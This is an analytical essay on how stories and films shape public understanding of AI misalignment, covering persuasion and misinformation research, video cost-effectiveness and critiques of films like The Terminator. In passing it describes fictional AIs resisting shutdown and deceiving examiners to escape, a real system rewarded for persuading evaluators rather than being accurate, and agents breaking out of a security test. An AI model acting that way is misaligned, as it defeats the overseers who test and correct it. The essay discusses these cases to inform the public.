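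Oschatz and Marker's overall advantage for stories, 0.14, is well within Rahmani and colleagues' interval of −0.13 to 0.60, so the two reviews don't conflict. However, Rahmani and colleagues included only audio and video, while almost half of Oschatz and Marker's studies used print. It is unclear which medium suits stories better. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Oschatz and Marker's estimates of immediate effects show the opposite pattern, with 0.23 for print and 0.08 for audio and video, although that difference could be chance.

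The idea that an AI can do harm without being hostile is a belief, so these experiments give little reason to expect a drama to teach it better than a clear explanation would, provided people are willing to listen to the explanation. A drama looks more promising for getting people who already accept the idea to write to their representative.

### Audience size and cost

Online video has the most detailed public figures on what an audience costs. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing time various AI safety channels produce per dollar. They counted the creators' own time as a cost, even when nobody paid for it, and subtracted income from advertising. Where creators didn't supply their viewing data, they generally assumed that people watched a third of each video. They then adjusted the total for quality:

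quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. It is 1 for a random sample of humanity and usually between 1 and 10. Abramovitch and Chen suggest it could reach a billion if the only viewer were the president of the United States. Qf is the fidelity of the message, which they judge by comparison with the videos of Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to cover AI safety. If they would swap four minutes of a video for one minute of an average Miles video, Qf is 0.25. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much they agree with the video's message.

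On this measure, good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. But Qf is one person's opinion of the video, including how important its message is. It doesn't involve asking viewers questions, so it doesn't measure fidelity in the sense of what an audience ends up understanding.

The weights can easily change the result tenfold. Abramovitch and Chen gave Michael Trazzi's TikTok clips a combined quality weight of 0.1 and his YouTube channel 0.2. Trazzi replied with weights of 1 and 2.7. Miles calculated that Abramovitch and Chen had understated his own cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 12, mostly because they left out his videos for another channel and overstated his funding. The ranking also depends on the unit. Abramovitch and Chen concluded that short clips were not among the most cost-effective formats. But when a commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar,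 Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and the runner-up had 36.

Without quality weights, it is possible to compare several forms, at least roughly.

| Form | Audience and cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Video retelling *AI 2027* | 8.9 million views, about $160,000 | about 550 |
| Video about the chatbot Grok, by the same team | 2.7 million views, about $174,000 | about 150 |
| *Writing Doom*, a short fiction film | 507,000 views, $20,000 | about 230 |
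| Newspaper and magazine articles about AI risk | Mostly estimated from circulation | about 250 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 120 million people, $8 million | about 8 |

The first two rows come from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that began making story-led videos about AI in 2025. The others come from Abramovitch and Chen's post and the comments on it. Some of the figures are guesses. The one for *Writing Doom* assumes that people watched a third of the film and that it cost no more than the prize it won. The advertisement's cost excludes production. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* puts the average for AI safety video at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

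All the videos did far better than the advertisement, but that comparison doesn't test storytelling, because the advertiser was paying for access to someone else's audience. A better comparison is with the articles from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity. The articles cost about as much per minute of attention as the story-led videos. The Observatory thinks its readership estimates may be too high, but even so, these figures don't show that stories get attention more cheaply than articles.

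The two 80,000 Hours videos also show how hard it is to predict the size of an audience. The team had expected the first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. They credit its success partly to the story, but also to the presenter, the cinematic look, the popularity of *AI 2027* and a newsletter to 500,000 people. The second video had most of the same advantages and got less than a third of the views. People watched both videos for only about nine minutes per view, so many missed most of the argument.

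80,000 Hours doesn't have good data on who watched the videos or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Because that range is hundredfold, small differences in cost per minute don't matter much.

Cinema has different economics because the audience pays. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feature film costs $50 million and ten million people watch it for two hours. That is 24 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is low compared with a YouTube video. But if an AI safety group spends $100,000 advising the screenwriters and investors pay for everything else, the group gets 12,000 viewer-minutes for each of its own dollars. The investors can ignore the advice, however, and the film may spread an idea the group thinks is wrong.

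### What dystopian stories can teach by accident

Rahmani and colleagues' average includes effects that nobody planned. Some of their studies tested whether drinking on television makes viewers drink more, or whether conspiracy thrillers make people believe in conspiracies. A film that strongly influences its audience may do so in ways its makers would not have chosen.

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) studied how dystopian fiction affects attitudes to political violence. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which oppressed people rebel against a cruel elite, and watched scenes from the film, while others saw nothing. They then rated actions against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). Across three experiments with 550 people, the average rating for violent protest was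 27 in the *Hunger Games* group and 21 in the group that saw nothing, and for armed rebellion the averages were 27 and 20. Ratings for civil disobedience hardly differed, so the story seems to have made people more tolerant of violence in particular.

Violent images alone don't seem to explain this. In the second experiment, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which aren't about overthrowing tyrants, and showed no significant increase in support for political violence. In the third, some participants read and watched real news about the 2013 and 2014 anti-government protests in Thailand, including footage of tear gas and bloody injuries. According to Jones and Paris's account for Good Authority, a political science website, the news had little effect on attitudes.

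The results are less solid than they look. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. In the third experiment, ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion were about five points higher among people who saw *The Hunger Games* than among those who saw nothing, but neither difference was significant. Average ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, and the experiments measured opinions, not behaviour. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that fiction alone would send people into the streets to break things.

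They found no evidence for a more familiar worry, that dark stories make people cynical about politics. People exposed to *The Hunger Games* trusted politicians about as much as people who weren't, and supported open debate slightly more.

Many stories about AI have a similar plot, in which a few ordinary people fight back against a ruthless company or machine that is in control. Jones and Paris didn't test any of these stories, but a film-maker who wants viewers to support safety testing could reasonably ask a preview audience whether they now also think attacking a data centre would be justifiable.

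How far a story moves people may depend on the audience. Jones and Paris cite work by the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, which found that science fiction about killer robots did not affect the general population's attitudes to autonomous weapons but did appear to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction.

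## What audiences remember, true and false

Researchers who study persuasion mostly ask whether people agree with a story's message. Psychologists who study memory have asked more narrowly whether people come to believe a story's false statements about the real world.

### Planting false facts in a story

In the standard experiment, psychologists write several versions of a short story. A character says the capital of Russia is Moscow in one version and St Petersburg in another, while a neutral version doesn't name the capital. Readers later take a general knowledge test that includes a question about the capital. What people answer after reading the neutral version shows how often readers would have given each answer anyway, so the experimenters can work out the effect of the true and false versions.

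*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read stories containing true and false statements, then answered questions about the facts. Readers gave more correct answers after seeing true statements and more wrong answers after seeing false ones, even about fairly well-known facts. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. After a week, the stories most influenced answers to questions that people had also answered in the first session.

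Readers knew that some of their answers came from the stories. But they also became more likely to think they had known those answers before the experiment began, even when the answer was an error that people rarely made without reading the story. Someone who picks up a false idea about AI from a film might also remember it as something they have always known, and so have no reason to discount it as fiction.

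Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, studied general claims about how the world works, which are closer than the names of capitals to what a film about AI might convey. They gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, whose characters discuss 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. The students then judged whether statements on those topics were true in everyday life. They were wrong 14.5% of the time when the story had been accurate and 29.4% when it had been inaccurate. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, were also wrong 14.5% of the time. The false claims roughly doubled the errors, while the true ones made no measurable difference, probably because most students already knew the truth.

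Prior knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from false statements in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people took a test before reading stories that contained false statements. The statements misled them as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't, and misled some people even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

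A story can also teach people things that nobody in it says. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote stories in which readers could combine two separate statements to deduce a third. Readers made these deductions and remembered them, whether they were true or false, and even when many sentences separated the two statements. Suppose a character in a film says that only a conscious machine can disobey orders, and much later another reports that the power grid's control system has disobeyed. Viewers can deduce that the system is conscious, but a scientific adviser checking the script line by line could easily miss the implication.

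### Films about real history

Films often change the facts about history to improve the plot, as they do with AI. Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009), in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, tested how this affects students who have also read an accurate account. The students read short texts on historical subjects and watched five-minute clips from films on the same subjects. Each clip included some information that agreed with the text and some that contradicted it. In *U-571*, for example, Americans plan to capture an Enigma code machine from a German submarine, but in reality the British navy captured the materials needed to break the code.

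A week later, the students took a test on the texts. Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn* reports that when a clip agreed with the text, students who had seen it recalled about 50% more than those who had only read the text. When a clip contradicted the text, students gave the film's version up to half the time. Many were confident in these wrong answers, and some thought they had read them in the text, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*.

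The gain from accurate clips is a good argument for dramatising an idea, provided that the film gets it right and viewers also read about it. Jarrett (2009), in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*, notes that the students found the texts more interesting when they had seen a clip. But the losses from inaccurate clips occurred among people who had the correct answer in front of them in writing. Most people who watch a thriller about AI will never read an accurate account of misalignment, so they have even less to check the film's version against.

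### Plain text can mislead people too

None of this shows that stories are worse than other ways of presenting the same material. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015), people read false statements in either a coherent story or a list. They found the story more engaging, but the list misled them more. One explanation is that people reading a story concentrate on how the events fit together and pay less attention to minor details. When readers had to fill in missing letters, which forced them to attend to individual words, the story misled them more.

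If that explanation is right, a wrong date that a character mentions in passing may do little harm, but a wrong mechanism that viewers have to follow to understand the plot may do more. Most of these experiments planted false details that the plot didn't depend on, so they may underestimate how well people remember an error that drives the story.

Accurate writing can also leave people with false beliefs. *It's Easy to Put Oneself in the Shoes of Others* describes geography lessons in which some pupils learned about life in Egypt from a factual text and others from real people's accounts of their own lives. Among pupils who read the factual text, the average number of misconceptions rose from 0.47 beforehand to 1.88 in the notes they wrote afterwards. Among those who read the personal accounts, it went from 0.63 to 0.79. These accounts were true, so the result isn't evidence that invented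 plots would do as well, but it suggests that even a factual article about AI may leave readers with misconceptions.

*The life history theory of the Lord of the Rings* reports a randomised trial in which students learned a biological theory about how living things divide their energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Some read an article that explained the theory through Tolkien's characters, and others read one that used facts. The Tolkien readers found their article more fun, clearer and more memorable, and thought it had helped them more with the exam, but they did no better on the exam questions. Viewers could similarly tell film-makers that a film helped them understand AI, even if they learned no more than they would have from a factual account.

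### False beliefs that grow

Persuasive effects usually shrink in the weeks after people see a story, but the effects of false statements in fiction may not. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 58 people a version of the kidnapping story and 23 others an unrelated one. They tested half the participants' beliefs immediately and the other half's two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the story's false claims moved readers 0.34 points away from the truth immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers were also slightly less certain of their answers than normal just after reading, but not two weeks later.

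Psychologists call a delayed increase of this kind a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter's explanation, which they did not test directly, is that people discount a claim while they remember that it came from fiction, but forget its source sooner than the claim itself. The increase is also uncertain, because different people answered at the two times and the rise of 0.27 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. There is firmer evidence that the gap between the effects of true and false claims widened, from 0.34 points to 0.76. Still, the false beliefs showed no sign of fading, which is a reason to question viewers again a few weeks after a screening.

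### Which corrections work

The simplest remedy, telling people that a story may contain errors, failed in tests with both written stories and films. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio found that a warning did not reduce the number of false answers students took from the stories. Making the stories easier to read, to leave students more attention for checking, didn't help either. Butler and Zaromb's team found that students who heard a general reminder that popular films can be inaccurate were misled as often as those who heard no reminder.

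History teachers sometimes ask students to find the errors in films as an exercise in critical thinking. Umanath, Butler and Marsh tested this on 36 students with nine film clips and nine accurate texts. The students caught only 35% of the errors, according to Duke Today's *Historical Inaccuracies In Movies Can Hinder Learning* (2012), and those looking for errors learned as much false information as those simply watching. When the experimenters told students afterwards what the errors were, the students learned almost none of the false information.

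More demanding versions of the exercise help somewhat, though few people would choose to do them while watching a film. In Marsh and Fazio's last experiment, readers had to check every sentence for errors. This reduced the number of false answers, though Dreyer (2013) notes that people still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. Rapp and colleagues asked students to correct the kidnapping story in pencil as they read. The difference in mistakes between topics with false claims and topics with true ones fell from 14.9 percentage points to 4.4. But the students corrected only about half of the false claims, and they did much better on the ones they corrected than on the ones they missed. Some of that difference may reflect what they already knew.

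The best remedy in the film experiments was to tell students before the clip exactly what it would get wrong and what was true. Butler and Zaromb's team found that these specific warnings substantially reduced errors, while their university reported that the warnings completely negated the clips' misleading effect. But Rapp and colleagues cite an experiment with written stories in which clearly identifying false information made people rely on it more. The film warnings may have worked better because they also supplied the correct answer.

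So a label such as "this film is a work of fiction" or "experts disagree about AI" probably won't do much to stop viewers from learning the film's errors. A useful note would name the error and correct it: "In the film, the system attacks people after it becomes conscious. An AI could cause the same harm without being conscious or wanting to hurt anyone." Showing the note before the film would spoil many thrillers. Feedback afterwards also worked in Umanath's experiment, so the note could reasonably come at the end of the film, before viewers leave or start the next video.

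A discussion after a screening could begin by asking the audience what they think the film got wrong, but someone then has to give them the answers. Otherwise, most people will go home with most of the errors uncorrected. A quiz without answers might even do harm. In Marsh, Meade and Roediger's experiments, the stories had the strongest effect after a week on questions that people had already answered once.

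Specific corrections only help people who see them, which may be everyone in a classroom but only the few who stay for the discussion in a cinema. They may also wear off. The students in the film experiments took their test after one week, and Butler told Live Science that over a longer time people might forget the warning and remember only the false information. It is more reliable to get the mechanism right in the script and save corrections for errors the plot needs.

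### What happens when viewers tell other people

Many people will hear about a film's idea from someone who has seen it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people, who discussed triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that gave different views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

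In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the next stage, and three survived to the end, all of them distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, two of which survived. The chains ended up discussing different things, including breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. On average, 87% of the information in one chain's final message was missing from another's, compared with 53% at the start.

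The alarming share of the message grew as people passed it on, because they dropped reassuring statements faster than worrying ones. By the tenth stage, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its first-stage level and the number of positive ones to about 11%, according to curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data. Listeners' own opinions of the risk also moved towards the tone of what they heard.

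Retelling doesn't always make people more afraid. Speakers tended to adjust the message to suit what they already thought, and the participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics. In computer simulations of the process, a balanced message became alarming in a group of worried people and reassuring in a group of relaxed ones. As people retell a careful film about misalignment, those who expect killer robots might therefore turn it into something like *The Terminator*, while those who think AI risk is hype might turn it into a silly film about a faulty computer.

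In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass written messages along 14 chains, each starting with balanced articles. Half the chains covered nuclear energy, which people dread, and half covered food additives, which they dread less. Across the chains, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives, and the negative share rose significantly along the chain only for nuclear energy. People particularly dread risks that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. An AI takeover fits that description very well, so messages about it may be especially prone to becoming more negative as people pass them on.

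Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy by splitting each chain in two after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message. This person distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was not significantly less negative. With only seven chains on each subject, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Reading a balanced article after a film about AI may therefore correct what viewers say about how AI goes wrong without making them less alarmed.

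Neither experiment began with a film, and a striking scene that everyone has watched might survive retelling better than a fact from a newspaper article.

### Claims with no answer key

The experimenters could mark "St Petersburg" wrong because anyone can look up the capital of Russia, but nobody can yet check whether an AI system will escape human control by 2040. A test of what viewers learned about the future can therefore only compare their beliefs with what the film-makers meant to convey or with what experts currently think.

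A film's makers can test whether viewers understood its main idea, even if the idea itself turns out to be false. If the idea is that an AI could cause a disaster without being hostile, they can ask viewers whether it requires a hostile AI, and the correct answer is no. Some films also make claims about the present, such as what an existing system did in a safety test, and people can fact-check those.

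Corrections to stories about AI's future are harder to write because there are no settled answers to check them against. A history teacher can tell a class that the British navy captured the Enigma materials, and nobody is likely to argue. A note saying that AI could be dangerous without being conscious gives a widely held argument, but a sceptical viewer may see it as one more opinion from the people who made the film. Specific corrections may work less well when people dispute them.

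A story's setting may also matter. The kidnapping story takes place in a recognisable university town, and its characters talk about toothbrushes and seat belts. Viewers might be more guarded about a film with time travel and laser weapons, so Skynet might mislead them less than these experiments suggest. Errors in a realistic drama about an AI company could then be riskier than errors in a film like that.

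### Weighing true beliefs against false ones

Someone choosing between a film and an article can calculate the combined effect of reach and accuracy. In an invented example, two million people watch a film about misalignment, which leaves 5% of them with the right mechanism and 15% with a false one, such as the idea that an AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. An article reaches 50,000 readers and leaves 40% with the right mechanism and 2% with a false one. The comparison also depends on how much harm a false belief does relative to the benefit of a true one. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, two false beliefs cancel out one true one.

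| | Film | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| People with the right mechanism | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| People with a false mechanism | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Net benefit | 100,000 − 300,000*w* | 20,000 − 1,000*w* |

The film does better when

100,000 − 300,000*w* > 20,000 − 1,000*w*

which simplifies to 80,000 > 299,000*w*, or *w* < 0.27. In other words, the film wins only if it takes nearly four false beliefs to do as much harm as one true belief does good.

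A larger audience barely raises the threshold. If four million people watch the film, it rises only to 0.30, and no audience can raise it above 0.33, because the film always creates three false beliefs for every true one. Improving the film helps much more. If a better script or a specific correction before the credits cut the share of viewers with a false belief from 15% to 5%, the threshold would rise to 0.81 with the original audience.

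The percentages should include only beliefs that the film caused. If 200,000 of the 300,000 viewers with a false idea already had it from *The Terminator*, the film is responsible for only the other 100,000, and the threshold is again 0.81. Viewers who already understood misalignment should be left out too, so film-makers need to know what people believed before they watched.

Surveys can't measure *w*, because it depends on what the false belief leads people to do. It is close to zero for a harmless mistake such as a wrong date, but a viewer who decides that AI is safe until it becomes conscious might oppose the tests that the film was meant to promote. That could easily do as much harm as a correct belief does good, which would make *w* equal to 1, and the film would then do more harm than good overall.

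The comparison also assumes a choice between one film and one article. A film usually costs far more, and the same money might pay for five articles. If each article reached a different 50,000 people, the five would leave 100,000 readers with the right mechanism, as many as the film, and only 5,000 with a false one. The film could not beat that at any positive value of *w*. Its makers would have to argue that 250,000 people willing to read about misalignment are much harder to find than two million willing to watch a thriller.

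## How film plots reshape ideas about AI

The false belief in that example, that an AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious, is common in films because it helps screenwriters. Four other changes to the idea of misalignment also help them: giving the machine a body, making it hate people, reducing an industry to one machine and one inventor, and staging a war that people can win. An adviser who wants a writer to drop one of these will probably have to suggest a replacement that serves the same purpose in the plot.

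### What a plot needs from a machine

A robot can walk into a room or chase someone, and an actor can play it, but a program running in a data centre gives a camera almost nothing to film. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) groups 115 fictional AIs, chosen by Japanese critics and a writer, by features such as human shape and language ability. The largest group contains 46 humanlike characters. Another 25 are networked systems that run buildings, cities or armies, as Skynet does, and none of these appeared before 1970. Only seven of the 115 come from films, and the critics and writer deliberately chose a varied set, so these counts describe science fiction as a whole better than what a typical cinemagoer sees.

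Many people think of robots first when they think of AI. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). About 37% named robots or androids, while 20% named an existing technology such as speech recognition. A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* described stories about humanlike robots that either serve us or try to exterminate us as "very common and very problematic".

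Hatred is a useful motive for a machine villain in a film because audiences understand it immediately. A machine that harms people because they are in the way of some unrelated goal needs explaining, which slows the action. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) says that nearly all careful accounts of the danger are about indifferent machines. Eden considers it implausible that hostile machines would suddenly appear, because this assumes that a human trait would arise in a machine for no reason.

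Fighting is common in AI films. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to sort the synopses of 113 films into groups of passages with similar vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the text the software could classify, was about AI as an enemy, and its typical words included "grab", "shoot", "gun" and "run". The next largest, with 22%, was also full of battles, but with the AIs on the human side, mostly in *Star Wars*. Passages about governments and their computers, as in *WarGames*, made up only 8%. These are shares of text, not of films, and grouping passages by vocabulary doesn't show why the characters fight. The figures are therefore much better evidence that films turn AI into a war than that they portray it as motivated by hatred.

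Consciousness gives a writer a turning point. Real technology tends to improve bit by bit, which makes it hard to say when the trouble starts, but in *Terminator 2* Skynet becomes self-aware at exactly 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. A conscious machine can also be a character whom viewers fear or pity. In Osawa and colleagues' collection, 97 of the 115 AIs belonged to groups whose average score for consciousness was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 18 were simple machines, with an average of 0.08.

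A single inventor gives the audience someone to follow and to blame. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues examined 142 influential films featuring AI, released between 1920 and 2020. Eighty-six of them showed or mentioned the AI's makers, only 116 people in all. The films presented a third of these makers as geniuses. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, for example, works out time travel in a single night. The study was mainly about gender (92% of the makers were male), but its counts also show how small the industry looks on screen. Not every film has a lone inventor, though. In 32 films a company made the AI, and in ten of those no individual scientist was in charge.

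In a film about a war with AI, people have to be able to win, or there is no suspense. As skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says of *The Terminator*, there would be no film if humans didn't stand a chance. In reality, people might have nothing to fight if an AI system were far more capable than they were, and they might never have a reason to fight one that slowly made their country's institutions dependent on it.

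Plenty of fiction avoids some or all of these five changes. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba analysed how fictional works portray people living alongside AI and found characters with many different roles and degrees of independence. The changes are habits that writers can break, and some of the best-known films partly do.

### Five films and the ideas they touch

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 discovers that two astronauts are discussing whether to disconnect it. HAL believes this would endanger the mission and kills everyone on board except one man. A viewer can correctly learn that a machine may resist being switched off simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. In the film, people on Earth share some of the blame. A recording reveals that during the voyage they had trusted only HAL with the mission's real purpose, so it had to hide that purpose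 from the crew it worked with.

HAL's shutdown in *2001* is less helpful. The surviving astronaut enters HAL's memory room and removes its modules by hand while it pleads with him to stop. A system with copies in several data centres has no single room where someone could do this. The pleading also makes HAL seem to be having a breakdown, so viewers may conclude that one computer went wrong, when the more general problem is what its makers told it to do.

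*The Terminator* is closer to the technical argument than its reputation suggests. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the defence network "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the sequel, Skynet's operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Viewers can learn from this that it is dangerous to give weapons to a system nobody can reliably stop. But most of the first film is about a muscular, human-looking assassin sent back in time, and humans and machines are fairly evenly matched in the future war. The sequel also has Skynet turn on people just after it becomes self-aware, so viewers can easily mistake self-awareness for the cause.

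Machines in *The Matrix* keep people in capsules, feed them a simulated world and use their bodies as a source of energy. Eden calls this a highly unlikely reason to farm humans, and it makes little physical sense, since people take in more energy as food than anyone could get back from them. The mistake also gives the machines a reason to keep everyone alive, whereas machines that were indifferent to people would have no use for them. The hatred that many people attribute to Skynet actually appears in this film, when one of the machines' agents describes humanity as a plague. Viewers can usefully learn from *The Matrix* that it is dangerous to rely on a system they can't inspect. The people in the simulation can't judge the machines fairly, because everything they know comes from the machines.

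In *Her*, a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that has only a voice. He later learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. The operating systems eventually develop interests that people can't share, so they leave, harming nobody. *Her* is a rare film in which machines' aims differ from ours without any hostility. But it encourages viewers to believe that Samantha's feelings are real, when a chatbot's statement that it loves someone is poor evidence that it feels anything. The company that sells Samantha hardly appears, so viewers learn little about how it might profit from keeping lonely customers attached.

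In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Nathan is really testing whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping it escape. It can, and it leaves Caleb locked inside the house, apparently because it has no more use for him rather than out of hatred. The film correctly shows that a system may learn to tell its examiner what he wants to hear, and that a test may measure something other than what the examiner thinks. It also shows that AI depends on more than one man's brilliance, since Nathan builds his AIs with data that his company has taken from people without permission.

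Much of the rest of *Ex Machina* hides these points. Nathan works alone in a house reachable only by helicopter, and Ava has the body of an attractive young woman. People may leave arguing about whether Ava was conscious, even though it could have deceived Caleb just as well without being conscious.

Americans find some of these films more believable than others. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 54% thought *Her* portrayed AI realistically, compared with 44% for *2001*, 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*. The survey didn't cover *Ex Machina*. But finding a portrayal realistic doesn't seem to mean applying it to oneself. In the same survey, 57% disagreed that they could develop an emotional relationship with an AI, and nobody in the accompanying discussion groups thought people could have a bond like the one in *Her*.

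### How the films compare with AI in 2026

The discussion groups were wrong about that. People now form attachments to chatbots without needing a robot's face, and one model can hold a vast number of conversations at once, as Samantha does. *Her* was therefore a good guide to how people would use AI, although nobody has established that any AI system has feelings.

*Ex Machina* also looks more accurate than it did, at least about testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a system that became better at convincing its evaluators, but not at being right. It learned to persuade because the people scoring it rewarded persuasive answers. Unlike the film's robot, it had no body and didn't need to want its freedom.

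Some of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test in July 2026 resembled HAL in that they kept trying riskier ways of finishing their tasks. But the agents were software without bodies, there were several of them, and the company's account doesn't depend on any of them becoming conscious. Staff could respond by investigating what had happened and changing how they ran their tests, whereas a film might end in a war.

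Of the five changes, the single inventor is probably the furthest from current practice. Large companies with thousands of staff, outside investors and suppliers build the most capable systems, and their competitors are close behind. A viewer who imagines Nathan in his house will expect that one person could stop the work. In reality, someone who refused to continue could resign, but the work would go on.

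Present-day incidents are good evidence that an AI can cause trouble without hating anyone, but they are weak evidence about how a conflict with a far more capable machine would go, or which film is the best guide to the future. The systems of 2026 are much less powerful than Skynet, and a future system could still do something more like *The Terminator* than like anything that has happened so far.

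### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who worry about AI wish nobody would mention *The Terminator*. On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said science fiction had damaged work on AI risk because people picture robots that loathe humanity and a lone time traveller, and so naturally find the whole subject ridiculous. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a cartoon fear. Yudkowsky told Harris that all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with a Terminator. He has a separate objection to treating films as evidence.

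Skluug collected these remarks to disagree with them. Skluug argues that the case for worrying about AI needs only two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* is a frightening story for the same two reasons. Asked whether the film's danger is real, skluug would answer that the AI part is, though the time travel isn't.

skluug points out that Skynet attacks people because they might switch it off, so critics who complain that it is motivated by hatred get the plot wrong. Its motive is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence: systems with very different goals may all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to win a war and one whose only goal is to make paper clips could each have a reason to disable the off switch.

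Another objection, made by the journalist Dylan Matthews in Vox, is that experts expect something quite different from a robot army. Matthews drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and described the second as one in which machines gain influence over people by being persuasive. Christiano replied that "influence" was meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Skluug accepts that *The Terminator* leaves out superintelligence, since its machines never do anything particularly clever. But if that is the main difference, the real risk is worse than the one in the film.

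Skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance backfires. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes a machine that kills everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. A famous film could even help. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects hitting the Earth, came out while astronomers were seeking support for tracking asteroids, which they then got. But this is weak evidence that films about AI would help. People had recently watched a real comet hit Jupiter, which also gave them reason to take the danger seriously, and Ord isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

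Skluug is right about the plot, and right that the resemblance is too close to deny honestly. But people's memories of the film matter more here than its script. If a journalist and a well-known podcaster who had thought about AI risk both associated *The Terminator* with malice, many other people probably do too. In a reply to skluug, a commenter, apparently Matthews, admits to not having seen the film for a while before writing the article. Someone who hears "yes, it's like *The Terminator*" will compare AI with the film they remember, which may contain more hatred than the real one.

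The two-claim summary also omits how an AI would come to have the wrong goals, which is the hardest part to guess. In *The Terminator*, Skynet is switched on, becomes self-aware and is suddenly dangerous. Viewers never see anyone give it a badly chosen goal or reward it for the wrong thing. The film is therefore a reasonable way to show people how serious the danger could be, but it doesn't prepare them to recognize it. A speaker could agree that the threat in the film is real, then add that a machine wouldn't need to become self-aware to be dangerous and that the first sign might be a system that does well on its tests for the wrong reasons.

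Piper also claims that the film makes the subject look silly. Nobody in this dispute supported that claim about audiences with more than personal experience. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents thought the *Terminator* films portrayed AI unrealistically, but people can find a film unrealistic and still worry about AI.

### Experiments on AI audiences

The best evidence comes from a survey about weapons that choose their own targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban these weapons, and critics accused it of using a science-fiction label to frighten people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, described on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. Half the respondents read a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents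 opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

Carpenter also asked whether such a comic-book label might make the issue seem trivial, and found no sign of that either. This is limited evidence against Piper's fear, because two words in a survey are much less vivid than a picture of a Terminator above a news story, and people may find it easier to take a weapon seriously than an office computer.

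The label "killer robots" may have had a different purpose. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Carpenter had already written on the blog Duck of Minerva that conversations with people in the campaign suggested the name was mainly meant to interest the media, and that it seemed to have worked. If so, the label helped the campaign reach more people without changing how much its message shifted each person's views.

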